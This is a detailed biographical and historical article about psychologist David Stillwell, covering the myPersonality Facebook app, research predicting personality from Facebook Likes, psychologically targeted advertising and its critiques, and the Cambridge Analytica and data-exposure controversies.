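# David Stillwell: from the myPersonality Facebook app to the psychometric evaluation of AI

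## Nottingham and the myPersonality app, 2007 to 2012

David Stillwell is a British psychologist. He is Professor of Computational Social Science at Cambridge Judge Business School and Academic Director of the Psychometrics Centre, a University of Cambridge research centre that is now part of the school. In 2007 he wrote myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave psychologists the test results of several million people and records of what a large minority of them did on Facebook. Since 2023 he has also worked on measuring AI systems, which involves much the same problem of using a set of answers to infer an ability that nobody can see.

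### Tests, constructs and the Big Five

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological traits and abilities with tests. A psychometric test has a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people's scores can be compared. It measures a construct, which is a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from behaviour. For example, they infer extraversion from behaviour such as ticking "strongly agree" next to "I make friends easily".

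The standard model of personality has five such constructs, the Big Five. *The Personality of Popular Facebook Users*, a 2012 paper that Stillwell co-wrote with Quercia, Lambiotte and others, describes the two ends of each. People high in openness are imaginative, and people low in it are conventional. Conscientiousness runs from organised to spontaneous, extraversion from outgoing to solitary, agreeableness from trusting to competitive, and neuroticism from prone to stress and worry to emotionally stable. A test taker gets a score for each trait, and most people score somewhere in the middle.

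Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when the measurement is repeated. Researchers can check it directly by giving the same people the same test again later and correlating the two sets of scores. Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting, because it measures how closely answers to statements about the same trait are correlated. For a scale with k statements and an average correlation of r between pairs of them, standardised alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For a given r, alpha rises sharply with the number of statements. When r is 0.3, two statements give an alpha of 0.46 and twenty give 0.90.

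Published figures fit that pattern. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* reports alphas between 0.84 and 0.93 for Facebook users who took a 100-statement Big Five test between 2007 and 2012. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* gives expected alphas of 0.38 to 0.72 for a ten-statement test with two statements per trait. But the expected correlation between repeat sittings of that short test is at least 0.79, so a low alpha on two statements does not mean that people's scores are unstable.

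Validity is how far a test measures what it is meant to measure, and it is harder to establish. A questionnaire could give the same person the same score every month and still capture only how that person likes to be seen. Psychologists therefore check whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct and correlate with behaviour the construct should predict. Before social networks, good records of everyday behaviour were expensive to collect, which is largely why a personality test inside Facebook interested researchers.

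### From economics to psychology

Stillwell came to psychology through a book his older brother brought home from an economics degree. He told Cambridge Judge Business School's *Meet our leading MBA professors* (2023) that as a teenager he liked how economics tried to explain all human behaviour with a few equations. Reading about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, persuaded him that this did not work in the real world, he said, so he chose psychology instead.

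All three of Stillwell's degrees are from the University of Nottingham. The Psychometrics Centre's *Dr David Stillwell* lists a BSc in psychology in 2007, an MSc in research methods in 2008 and a PhD in decision making in December 2012, though the library copy of the thesis is dated July 2013. His earlier interest in economics continued throughout the doctorate. In his thesis, *Intrapersonal Externalities*, Stillwell (2013) studied choices that change the value of a person's later choices. For example, practising the piano makes future practice more rewarding, while each cigarette makes the future a little worse. He asked whether people become addicted partly because those delayed effects are hard to learn. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Facebook for turning hundreds of millions of people into potential participants.

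Stillwell started the app in June 2007, between his first degree and his master's, before he had any post at Cambridge. In 2018, a Cambridge spokesperson told Varsity, the university's student newspaper, that myPersonality was a private venture, that Stillwell joined the university only in 2012, and that the app's data was stored on private servers outside the university. The February 2012 paper by Quercia and colleagues gives his address as Nottingham's School of Psychology. Some accounts confuse the sequence. Mumbrella's *Did a short research paper just unlock Facebook's psychometric blackbox?* describes him as a student academic at Cambridge in 2007, and CSaP's *Professor David Stillwell*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, places the app during his PhD. The dates matter because they bear on who was responsible for the consent forms and data storage.

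### How myPersonality worked

In May 2007 Facebook began letting outside developers build quizzes and games that ran inside the site and, with a user's permission, read that user's profile. Stillwell launched myPersonality the following month. Its default test was a Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of statements used as a substitute for a commercial test, the NEO Personality Inventory.

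New users first saw a consent form, which explained how their answers would be used in research and how to delete them later. They then filled in the questionnaire, which, according to Stillwell's thesis, ended with a separate request to share Facebook profile information. Sharing was optional. Users who wanted to share had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a Facebook pop-up window, according to the *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015). Users then saw their five scores as a chart with a written description. They could also take more than twenty other tests, including an IQ test and a 336-statement personality questionnaire that cost about $4.

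The researchers could record the age, sex, location, status updates and friendship links of users who agreed. After Facebook introduced Likes in February 2009, they could also record which pages a user had Liked, such as those about bands, brands and causes. In the files they later shared, they replaced names and Facebook ID numbers with new codes. Stillwell and Kosinski write that they never recorded data about users' friends. However, the thesis lists friendship networks, which show who knows whom, among the data offered to other researchers. The two statements are consistent if "data" means the friends' own profiles.

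Stillwell told Gizmodo, a technology news site, that past users could remove their data through the app until he fully disabled it in 2017. After that they had no way to withdraw, which he defended as normal practice for anonymised research data.

### Why it spread

Stillwell planned to show the questionnaire to his 50 Facebook friends, according to the project website. *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences* (Kosinski, Matz and colleagues, 2015), which Stillwell co-wrote, puts the number at 150. Friends of friends began taking the test too, and soon thousands of people were taking it each day.

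Participants received feedback on their results instead of money. Stillwell could never have paid millions of people to take part. In an interview with Chinwag, which ran a conference where he spoke, he said that people have always liked magazine quizzes, and that a company might pay up to £100 for one employee to take the kind of test he was giving away.

Feedback explains why people took the test, but explains less well why they passed the app on to friends. Kosinski and colleagues credit a feature that let users invite friends to rate their personality. Friends who came to give a rating often took the test too. In *A FaceBook App Based on the Big 5 Personality Dimension* (2007), a blogger who tried the app in its first year hoped that friends who saw the results might "deal with me better", and warned mischievous ones not to tamper with them. Timing also helped. myPersonality was the first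 app of its type on Facebook, and slicker later imitations drew much less interest.

### How many people took part

Published counts disagree, including those from Stillwell and his co-authors. Other figures appear in press reports such as The Week's *Another Facebook data leak exposed sensitive information on 3 million users*, which relays a New Scientist investigation.

| Source | Users or test takers | Shared Facebook data |
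|---|---|---|
| Quercia and colleagues | 5.5 million | around 40% |
| Stillwell's thesis | over 6 million | nearly half |
| Kosinski and colleagues | over 6 million | about 30%, or over 2 million |
| Stillwell and Kosinski | 6 million | about 40% |
| Varsity | over 6 million | about 2.4 million (Facebook's estimate: 4 million) |
| The Week | over 6 million | 3.1 million |
| Chinwag | nearly 7.5 million | no figure |

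The 6 million are people who took a questionnaire, nearly always the Big Five one. Chinwag's 7.5 million probably counts something else, perhaps completed tests. Kosinski and colleagues say that users retook the main test over 1.15 million times, so the number of completed tests must exceed 7 million, which would be close to Chinwag's number. The 7.5 million could also include people who opened the app but never finished.

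The number of people who shared their Facebook data is less certain, but two to three million is the safest estimate. Facebook's figure of 4 million may include everyone who gave the app any access, though this is a guess. In the lecture slides *Predicting Psychology from Social Data*, Stillwell (2018) wrote that 6 million people "opted in to submit their data", which can only be right if taking the test counts as opting in.

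### Kosinski, the shared data and the closure

In 2009 Stillwell met Michal Kosinski, then a graduate student in psychology at Cambridge, and invited him to join the project. Varsity credits both men with creating the app in 2007, but that was two years before they met. Kosinski gave the project a link to Cambridge while Stillwell was still a doctoral student at Nottingham. Kosinski was deputy director of the Psychometrics Centre from 2010 to 2014 and later became a professor at Stanford.

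Stillwell and Kosinski then gave other academics free access to the data, which was unusual for a dataset this valuable. Researchers registered as collaborators, agreed to terms and downloaded anonymised files for non-commercial work. The project site offered dozens of cleaned databases with notes and sample code, so a psychologist with no programming background could start quickly. Kosinski and colleagues counted nearly 200 researchers from over 100 institutions who had used the data by 2015, and Varsity reported about 280 people at nearly 150 institutions for 2018. Stillwell and Kosinski credit these collaborators with more than 100 papers. The two founders and their own co-authors produced the best-known studies, which predicted personality from Likes.

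The app closed to new users in 2012. Stillwell and Kosinski say they lacked the time to maintain it, which is easy to believe because they were two young academics running a service for millions of people, and Stillwell finished his doctorate and moved to Cambridge that year. The sharing continued until April 2018, around the time an exposed password became known and a few months before Facebook banned the app.

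Researchers continued to use files they had downloaded before the sharing stopped. *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling* used data that its researchers were approved to download in January 2018. They wrote again that June, after the sharing had stopped, and received permission to keep the data. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* tested how well ChatGPT could guess the traits of 1,000 myPersonality users from their status updates. Those users had agreed to research years before such a system existed.

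### What kind of sample it was

Psychologists have long relied on small groups of undergraduates, and myPersonality's sample compares well with those. In his thesis, Stillwell compared his users with a published survey of 510 traditional samples. Women made up 63% of his users and 71% of the traditional participants. More than 42% of his users lived outside the United States, compared with 17% in the traditional samples. The age range was no better. His users were 23.5 years old on average, about the same as in the older studies, and nearly half were between 18 and 24. The sample's size partly made up for this. Kosinski and colleagues count almost 100,000 users over 55, a small share of the total but far more than most studies of older people can recruit.

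The other attraction was that the data recorded what people had done for their own reasons, often long before they took a test, so nobody had to remember what they had liked or written. Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Facebook's algorithms choose which posts and people a user sees, so a Like partly reflects what Facebook chose to show.

In his slides, Stillwell rates the quality of the data above that of laboratory data, arguing that volunteers who want accurate feedback have no reason to cheat. Some evidence supports this. Where Kosinski and colleagues could compare the sex a user gave in a questionnaire with the one on the user's profile, the two matched 98.8% of the time. But sex is easy to report truthfully, so the match is weak evidence that people described their tidiness or temper fairly. The 2007 blogger, who liked the app, thought most people would not take the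 test seriously.

Self-selection is the more stubborn weakness. Users chose to take a personality test and then chose again whether to hand over their profiles, and people who say yes twice may well differ from those who don't in curiosity or in concern for privacy. Researchers can weight a sample to correct its age balance, but they cannot weight for a trait they have not measured in everyone else. Recruitment through friends adds a bias of its own, since people with many friends are more likely to receive an invitation. That is awkward for a study like that of Quercia and colleagues, who used the data to ask whether extraverts have more Facebook friends. (They do, slightly: the correlation was 0.2.)

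The sample was also much smaller than the headline number when an analysis needed several measures from the same person. For his thesis, Stillwell added tests of impulsivity and of how steeply people discount future rewards, and 18,278 users reported whether they smoked, drank or took drugs. Most of them had skipped at least one of the other measures. His analysis of who smokes included 1,082 people, and his analysis of drug dependence included 185.

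## Predicting personality from Facebook data at Cambridge, 2012 to 2017

Stillwell joined the Psychometrics Centre in 2012, when it was still in Cambridge's Department of Psychology. He was a research associate there in 2013, according to the Centre's *Statement on politics*, and its research manager by April 2014, when Pacific Standard's *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30* profiled him at 28. He then succeeded Kosinski as deputy director, probably later in 2014, the year Kosinski gave up the post. Stillwell still held the post in March 2018, according to Morgan (2018) in *Michal Kosinski*.

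In September 2015 he also became Lecturer in Big Data Analytics and Quantitative Social Science at Cambridge Judge Business School. He told the school that he was the first person it had hired specifically for big data, and that this was "a brave move" because he had no background in business.

In these years, Stillwell mainly studied whether the traces people leave online could stand in for a personality test. Three papers on this question, all in the journal PNAS, made him and his co-authors well known outside psychology.

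### From Likes to traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how much a person's Facebook Likes reveal about them. Thore Graepel, who worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, designed the study and analysed the data with Kosinski. Stillwell carried out the research with Kosinski and helped write the paper. He declared that he had earned money from myPersonality, which carried adverts and charged for its long test.

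They started with a table of 58,466 American users and 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the user had Liked the page and a 0 if not. About 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells held a 1, so the table was 99.7% zeros.

A regression with 55,814 predictors and about as many people would mostly fit noise. The researchers therefore shrank the table first, using singular-value decomposition, a method that finds groups of Likes that tend to go together and gives each user a score on each group. They kept the 100 strongest groups, or components (30 for attributes they knew for fewer users). Then they fitted an equation of the form

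trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀,

where each C is a user's score on one component. For attributes with two values, such as male or female, they used logistic regression, which gives a probability instead of a score. To check accuracy they split the users into ten parts, fitted the equation on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

A toy version has five users and four pages. The pages are real examples from Stillwell's studies, but the users and their scores are invented.

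| User | Salvador Dalí | Philosophy | Farm Town | Uncle Kracker | Openness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |

The two strongest components here are Dalí with Philosophy (C₁) and Farm Town with Uncle Kracker (C₂). A user's score on each is the number of its pages that the user Liked, after rescaling to whole numbers. The best-fitting equation is openness = 50 + 10C₁ − 10C₂. Someone who has never taken the test but Likes Philosophy gets a prediction of 60. Users B and C, who scored 64 and 56, also get a prediction of 60 because the component that distinguishes Dalí fans from Philosophy fans was too weak to keep.

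Real components are much less tidy. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, along with "Thunderstorms" and "The Colbert Report", and Kosinski later admitted he had very little idea why. Only 1,350 users had taken the intelligence test, and there were so many Likes to search through that some of the odder pairings may be flukes. Fewer than 5% of users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on weak hints from popular pages, such as Britney Spears.

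### How accurate the predictions were

For attributes with two values, Kosinski and colleagues reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For sex, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC was 0.95 for African Americans versus white Americans, 0.93 for men versus women, 0.88 for gay versus straight men, 0.85 for Democrats versus Republicans, and 0.75 for lesbian versus straight women. It was only 0.60 for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

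In their abstract, the researchers write that the model tells gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". The cases are pairs of one gay and one straight man, so the figure is easy to misread as the share of men who get the right label. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a cut-off that catches 80% of the gay men would also flag 20% of the straight men. Because only 4.3% of the men in the sample had profiles that marked them as gay, about 85% of the men flagged would be straight.

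For traits on a scale, the measure of accuracy was the correlation r between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. For the other three personality traits and life satisfaction, it was between 0.17 and 0.30. Squaring r gives the share of variation that a prediction explains, so Likes explained about 18% of the variation in openness scores.

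The paper compared predictions from Likes with the questionnaire's own retest reliability. When people took the openness scale twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, partly because the questionnaire was so short, with 20 statements for all five traits. Likes therefore predicted openness scores nearly as well as an earlier sitting did. For the other traits, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was roughly half the retest correlation.

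Later work found similar results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of studies using several kinds of social media data, with correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Correlations of this size are useful for describing groups but weak for describing one person.

### The computer against friends and spouses

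In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared the model's judgments with those of people who knew the user. According to the University of Cambridge's description at the time, the sample was 86,220 myPersonality users who had taken a 100-statement test and shared their Likes. Friends and relatives rated some of them on a 10-statement version, with one judge for 17,622 users and two for 14,410.

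The model's predictions correlated with users' own scores at 0.56 on average, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. The model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The university put the average user at 227 Likes, but a few people who Like a great many pages pull that average up. The median in the 2013 sample was 68, so for the typical user the model would have fallen just short of beating a friend. Kosinski told Morgan that about 200 Likes were enough to do better than "your own wife", which is 100 fewer than the published figure.

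"More accurate" means closer to people's ratings of themselves. If a man rates himself as calm and his wife rates him as irritable, her rating counts as wrong, even if everyone who has lived with him would agree with her. The comparison also favored the model. The researchers had fitted it to thousands of users' self-ratings, whereas friends saw nobody's answers and rated each trait using only two statements, and the noise in such a short scale lowers correlations. However, the friends' accuracy was close to the average from decades of earlier studies of how well people judge those they know, so they were not unusually poor judges.

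Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell partly got around the self-report problem by also predicting life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's personality scores predicted these better than friends' ratings did, and in some cases better than people's own test scores. This is stronger evidence than agreement with users' self-ratings, which wouldn't guarantee better predictions of life outcomes. It still doesn't show that the model measured personality better than friends did, because Likes also reflect age, class and politics, which are correlated with smoking and voting.

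### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) next tested whether a predicted trait could be used to change what people do. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Sandra Matz, then at Columbia Business School, did the analysis, and Stillwell and Kosinski were joint senior authors.

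Facebook let advertisers target Likes but not personality. The researchers therefore used myPersonality to find the average extraversion of people with each Like, kept Likes that were close to neutral on the other four traits, and aimed adverts at people with the most introverted or most extraverted Likes. "Stargate" was one of the introverted Likes, and "Making People Laugh" was one of the extraverted ones. This targeting was crude, since one Like was enough to put a person in an audience. In the myPersonality data, people with the "introverted" Likes were only 0.2 standard deviations below average in extraversion.

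In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, women in both audiences saw adverts designed for introverts or for extraverts. The second, for a crossword app in the United States, used the same design with openness instead of extraversion. The third, for a mobile game, used only the audience the company already targeted, which turned out to be introverted. Some people saw the company's standard text ("Ready? FIRE!"), and others saw a gentler one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day.

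| Campaign | Outcome | Matched advert, per 100,000 people reached | Comparison advert, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | purchases | 15 | 10 (mismatched) | 1.54 |
| Crossword app | installs | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | 1.30 |
| Mobile game | installs | 374 | 324 (standard) | 1.15 |

The researchers summarised this as up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. In the beauty campaign, matching produced one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women reached and made no difference to clicks. Matching did increase clicks in the crossword campaign, but its effect on installs came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever advert they saw.

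Small differences can still matter to an advertiser. The beauty retailer spent about £8 per purchase on matched advertising and between £10 and £16 on mismatched advertising. But no sensible company deliberately mismatches its adverts, so an ordinary advert is a more realistic comparison. Only the game campaign included one, and there the gain in installs was 15%. Better copywriting might explain part of that gain, though the researchers report a further analysis suggesting that it doesn't explain all of it.

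### Did the right people see the right adverts?

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson published a more basic objection, that the campaigns were not properly randomised. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advert, and it favours people who seem likely to respond to it. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people. If one sells more, the cause may be the advert or the people who saw it.

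Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this problem divergent delivery. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) argues that such tests make it impossible to separate the effect of an advert from the effect of the targeting.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agree that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies, but think the algorithms are unlikely to explain these results. The results give them some support, because each beauty advert sold better to the audience it was designed for. If Facebook had simply sent one advert to keener shoppers, that advert should have sold better in both audiences. To produce the observed pattern, the software would have had to find better customers for each advert specifically in the audience it matched.

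However, software built to find likely responders might do just that. The researchers controlled for age, and for sex in the crossword campaign, but Facebook gave them only group totals, so they could not compare the individuals who saw each advert. Delivery also appears to have been uneven. In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, the matched advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Eckles and his colleagues are right about the design. The campaigns are decent evidence that matched adverts, as Facebook delivered them, sold more, but much weaker evidence that personality was the reason.

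In a separate critique, Sharp and colleagues argued that the results count against psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected that interpretation in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

### Apply Magic Sauce

The 2013 paper ended with a link to You Are What You Like, a website where readers could try the method on themselves. Pacific Standard credits Stillwell with devising the site. Users took a personality test by sharing their Likes instead of answering questions, and saw estimates of how liberal, conscientious, shy or neurotic they were.

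Its successor, Apply Magic Sauce, was running by January 2015, when the University of Cambridge sent readers there to test themselves. It probably launched no earlier than the spring of 2014, when Pacific Standard was still describing the older site. Users of the early version gave it access to their Facebook accounts, according to The Independent's *What does Facebook know*. Stillwell said the aim was to show people what Facebook could predict from fairly innocuous data. In a later version, users downloaded their Facebook or Twitter archive and uploaded it to the Psychometrics Centre's tool. Companies and researchers could instead send data through an API, a direct link between their software and the Centre's models. The models' estimates included the Big Five, intelligence, happiness and political orientation.

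It was a business tool as well as a public demonstration. *Cambridge Judge Business School's Big data analytics* lists uses from marketing to crime detection, and about half of the Centre's work at the time involved companies, according to the University of Cambridge's *How to read a digital footprint*. The Centre had to approve organisations before they could use the models, and it set out four conditions:

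- **Control:** nobody should have predictions made about them without giving informed consent first.
- **Transparency:** people should see the results in a form they can understand.
- **Benefit:** predictions should improve a service and clearly benefit its users.
- **Relevance:** it should be clear why a prediction needs the data requested.

Apply Magic Sauce's *Our Vision* bases these rules on the Centre's experience and on a survey of more than 34,000 people. They are good rules, but the 2017 experiments are hard to reconcile with the one on consent. Matz and colleagues had approval from a Cambridge ethics committee and never learned who saw their adverts, so they could not have asked those people for permission. Yet they wrote that the experiments "revealed personal information that many would consider deeply private".

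The sales pitch to researchers also claimed more than the science supported. Apply Magic Sauce's *Increase the power of your research data* promises to reduce many of the biases of self-reports, because the predictions come from actual behaviour. But the researchers had trained the models on self-reports, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that models built this way keep some of the same problems.

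The Psychometrics Centre now lists Apply Magic Sauce among its past projects, on a website dated 2026.

### The warnings, and the charge of spreading the method

All three papers included privacy warnings. In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues wrote that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could infer people's sexual orientation or politics without their consent or knowledge, and that such predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life even when wrong. Withholding such information would offer little protection, because the model did not need explicit clues. In 2015, the researchers called for users to have full control over their digital footprints.

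In 2017, Matz and colleagues warned that an advertiser could aim a link at people with a Like typical of introverts. Anyone who clicked on it would unknowingly reveal to the advertiser that they were probably introverted. Privacy rules that let people opt out of tracking would not help, because the advertiser never collects their Likes. The researchers also worried that casinos could target people prone to gambling. Telling people about the targeting may not be enough either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested warnings on political adverts matched to people's openness, and the matched adverts were still more persuasive.

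Critics replied that publishing the method helps the people it warns about. Kosinski took most of this criticism, and some commentators linked the 2013 paper to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He told Morgan that saying the flu virus is deadly does not make it deadly, and that governments and companies were already doing this kind of profiling with far more data. He conceded that he might be giving "some bad guys some bad ideas". One apparent benefit was that Facebook made Likes private by default within weeks of the 2013 paper, though the timing alone doesn't prove the paper was the reason.

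Kosinski also said that the paper's main framing was privacy risk, which is only partly right. Privacy comes up in the introduction, but the conclusion first discusses better products and marketing, including the idea that insurance adverts could emphasise security to neurotic people. Stillwell was less combative. In the abstract for *A zero-item personality test*, a talk given after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, he asked whether such predictions were reliable, valid and unbiased, and whether anyone should use them in practice.

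Kosinski's defence is strongest for the statistics. Singular-value decomposition and regression are textbook methods, and any competent analyst could have combined them without reading the PNAS paper. The training data were harder to copy, because they had to include Likes and personality scores from the same people, and only registered academics could get such data from myPersonality.

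## Cambridge Analytica, the exposed data and Facebook's ban, 2014 to 2019

In early 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, one of the academics with access to myPersonality data, introduced Stillwell to a political consultancy that wanted to buy the data. Stillwell refused. Four years later the consultancy's work with Kogan became a worldwide scandal, and journalists, regulators and Facebook examined myPersonality much more closely too.

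### Kogan, SCL and a different kind of app

Kogan, a social psychologist, joined Cambridge's Department of Psychology in 2012. He ran his own lab and did not belong to the Psychometrics Centre. The consultancy was SCL, whose election business traded as Cambridge Analytica, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Despite its name, Cambridge Analytica had no connection with the university.

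In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told a parliamentary committee that he first built his Facebook app for research. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), for the SCL project and gave the app a new name and commercial terms. In the summer of 2014, a survey firm recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people to answer a questionnaire and log in to Facebook through the app. Each participant received three or four dollars, and SCL covered the cost of about $800,000.

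At the time, Facebook let apps read information about a user's friends if the friends' privacy settings allowed it. Kogan used this access to collect the names, birth dates, locations and Likes of people who had never used his app. *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout* (Fleishman, 2018) puts the total at up to 87 million people, or at least 290 for every paid participant.

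myPersonality's users took part for feedback, and they chose separately whether to share their profiles. Facebook found no evidence that the app had taken information about their friends. Kogan's terms also allowed GSR to sell the data and use it "for any purpose". Press reports usually call his app thisisyourdigitallife, but Kogan said that this was a later version, with only a few hundred users, and that SCL never received its data.

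### Two accounts of 2014

Stillwell, Kosinski and Kogan all agree that Stillwell refused to hand over the dataset. Stillwell and Kosinski gave their account on their project website and to Sky News, whose report Fox News relayed. Kogan gave his in writing and then in person, as recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

| | Stillwell and Kosinski | Kogan |
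|---|---|---|
| Why Stillwell refused | SCL's purposes were political | He had told users the data was for academic work |
| What happened next | They did not continue with the project | All three proposed selling SCL predictions from the Centre's models |
| Why the two left | They objected on ethical grounds | SCL would not pay $500,000, and they would not accept $100,000 |
| What the university heard | Concerns about Kogan's plans | A complaint that Kogan was cheating the Centre of money |

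According to Kogan, SCL proposed a budget of about $2 million, and he set aside $500,000 of it for the Centre's models. SCL then decided to pay only for data collection. Kogan suggested $100,000 as a compromise, the Centre refused, and SCL told him to drop the Centre from the project. John Rust, the Centre's director, complained to the university, and SCL wrote to the university in Kogan's defence.

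Kogan gave slightly different accounts of the $500,000. In his written evidence, he said Stillwell and Kosinski "requested" it, but eight days later he said he had thought of the sum himself. In both accounts, the two researchers would not sell their users' data but were willing to sell predictions to SCL Elections.

In the lines Fox News quotes from his emails, Kosinski calls Kogan's approach "highly unethical" but doubts that it is worth raising before Kogan gets the contract. GSR signed with SCL in June 2014, so he probably wrote this earlier, and he certainly didn't invent the objection after the scandal. The quoted lines don't explain what he thought was unethical. It could have been the political purpose, the way Kogan meant to collect data, or his plan to profit from the Centre's work.

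There is some evidence for the last of these. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks a Fight With England's Elite Cambridge University* (Davies, 2018) reports that the Centre feared Kogan would sell insights from its research without a proper licence. University lawyers and members of the Centre argued with him by email about intellectual property. The dispute went to arbitration, but the university eventually dropped its claim.

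Stillwell told Sky News that he and Kosinski "did not continue with the project", which suggests that they were part of it for a time. Most likely, they discussed a deal, objected to both Kogan's conduct and his terms, and left without supplying anything. That fits the Psychometrics Centre's statement that it never worked with SCL, if negotiations are not counted as work.

Kogan had nevertheless already used myPersonality data. Stillwell and Kosinski say Kogan and his students had access for academic projects in 2013 and 2014, and that he was asked to delete the data in 2014. He assured the university that he had deleted it and had never used it for SCL. The Psychometrics Centre says his assurances also covered the Centre's models and software. In March 2018 the University of Cambridge (2018) said it had found nothing to contradict his account, though his assurances are much weaker evidence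 than an inspection of his computers would have been.

### How accurate Kogan's scores were

Kogan told Parliament that the personality scores he gave SCL were "highly inaccurate", with all five traits right for about 1% of people and all five wrong for about 6%. If errors on different traits are independent, scores that are each right 43% of the time would produce roughly these figures. He did not define "right". If it meant placing someone in the correct third of the population, random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

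He also said the scores were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming everyone was average. Yet in an email quoted by The Outline, he put the correlation between predicted and actual scores at about 0.3 for every trait, similar to what Stillwell and Kosinski had published for Likes.

These claims can both be true. If actual scores have a standard deviation of 1, predictions have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is r, the average squared error is 1 + s² − 2rs. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1. When r is 0.3, the error is 1.4 if predictions vary as much as actual scores (s = 1), but 0.91 if they stay close to the average (s = 0.3).

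The Outline compared the model to flipping a coin, which is too harsh. With a correlation of 0.3 and bell-curve scores, the model would put about 60% of people on the correct side of the average. Kogan had an interest in making his product look worthless, but the published research supports his main point that such scores give little information about any one person. ICO (2020) also found evidence that SCL's own staff were concerned about their leaders' public claims of influence.

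### CubeYou and friends' data

In April 2018, Facebook suspended CubeYou, a second company with Cambridge links. According to the broadcaster CNBC, the data analytics firm had sold information from quizzes labelled as academic research. CubeYou said it had worked with the university from December 2013 to May 2015, according to Varsity's *Information watchdog questions University over political misuse of data*.

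The link was You Are What You Like, a site that predicted personality from Likes. The Nation's *Cambridge Analytica Showed Us the Dangers of 'Academic Commercialism'* traces the first version to Stillwell and Kosinski in 2011. A new version followed after the Centre began working with CubeYou. The new version's terms gave both organisations access to users' and their friends' Likes, email addresses, birthdays, and religious and political views.

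The people involved disagree about whose app this was. The university said CubeYou had exaggerated its connection and had only designed the interface for a website that used the Centre's models. Vesselin Popov, the Centre's executive director, told The Nation that CubeYou made the new app. Kosinski called the partnership a proof of concept that earned no money. Stillwell did not answer emailed questions. In March 2015, however, the app's website still credited Kosinski and Stillwell with developing it.

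The Psychometrics Centre says that no app it developed ever obtained profile information from users' friends, which can be true only if CubeYou counts as the developer. Popov said that the Centre analysed only users' and friends' Likes, showed the predictions immediately and never stored the other kinds of data. He said that Facebook allowed this use of friends' Likes at the time, but did not say whether the Centre kept the Likes. The Nation reports that by 2014 a Centre flyer claimed the site had generated "one of the largest databases of behavioral data in history", without saying which version of the app it meant. Even if the Centre kept nothing about friends, its models made predictions about people who had not agreed to it, which broke the first of the Centre's own rules.

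### From suspension to ban

Facebook suspended myPersonality on 7 April 2018, three weeks after newspapers broke the Cambridge Analytica story. Days later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that the company had found "a whole program" of such research at Cambridge University and wondered whether "something bad" was going on there.

The University of Cambridge replied that it would be surprised if Mark Zuckerberg had only just heard of the research. Its academics had published such research since 2013, and two Facebook employees co-authored a 2015 study that Kogan led. Facebook had also invited Stillwell to a 2011 workshop promoting the use of its data in research, according to Stillwell and Kosinski, and had invited Kosinski to present myPersonality results in 2015.

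In May, New Scientist reported that a working username and password for the myPersonality files had been on the public code-sharing site GitHub for about four years. SC Media's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed* says anyone who found the login could use it. Stillwell and Kosinski blame an American professor who put the login in a file meant for students. They closed the professor's account when they learned of this in April 2018, and say it was the only such case in nine years.

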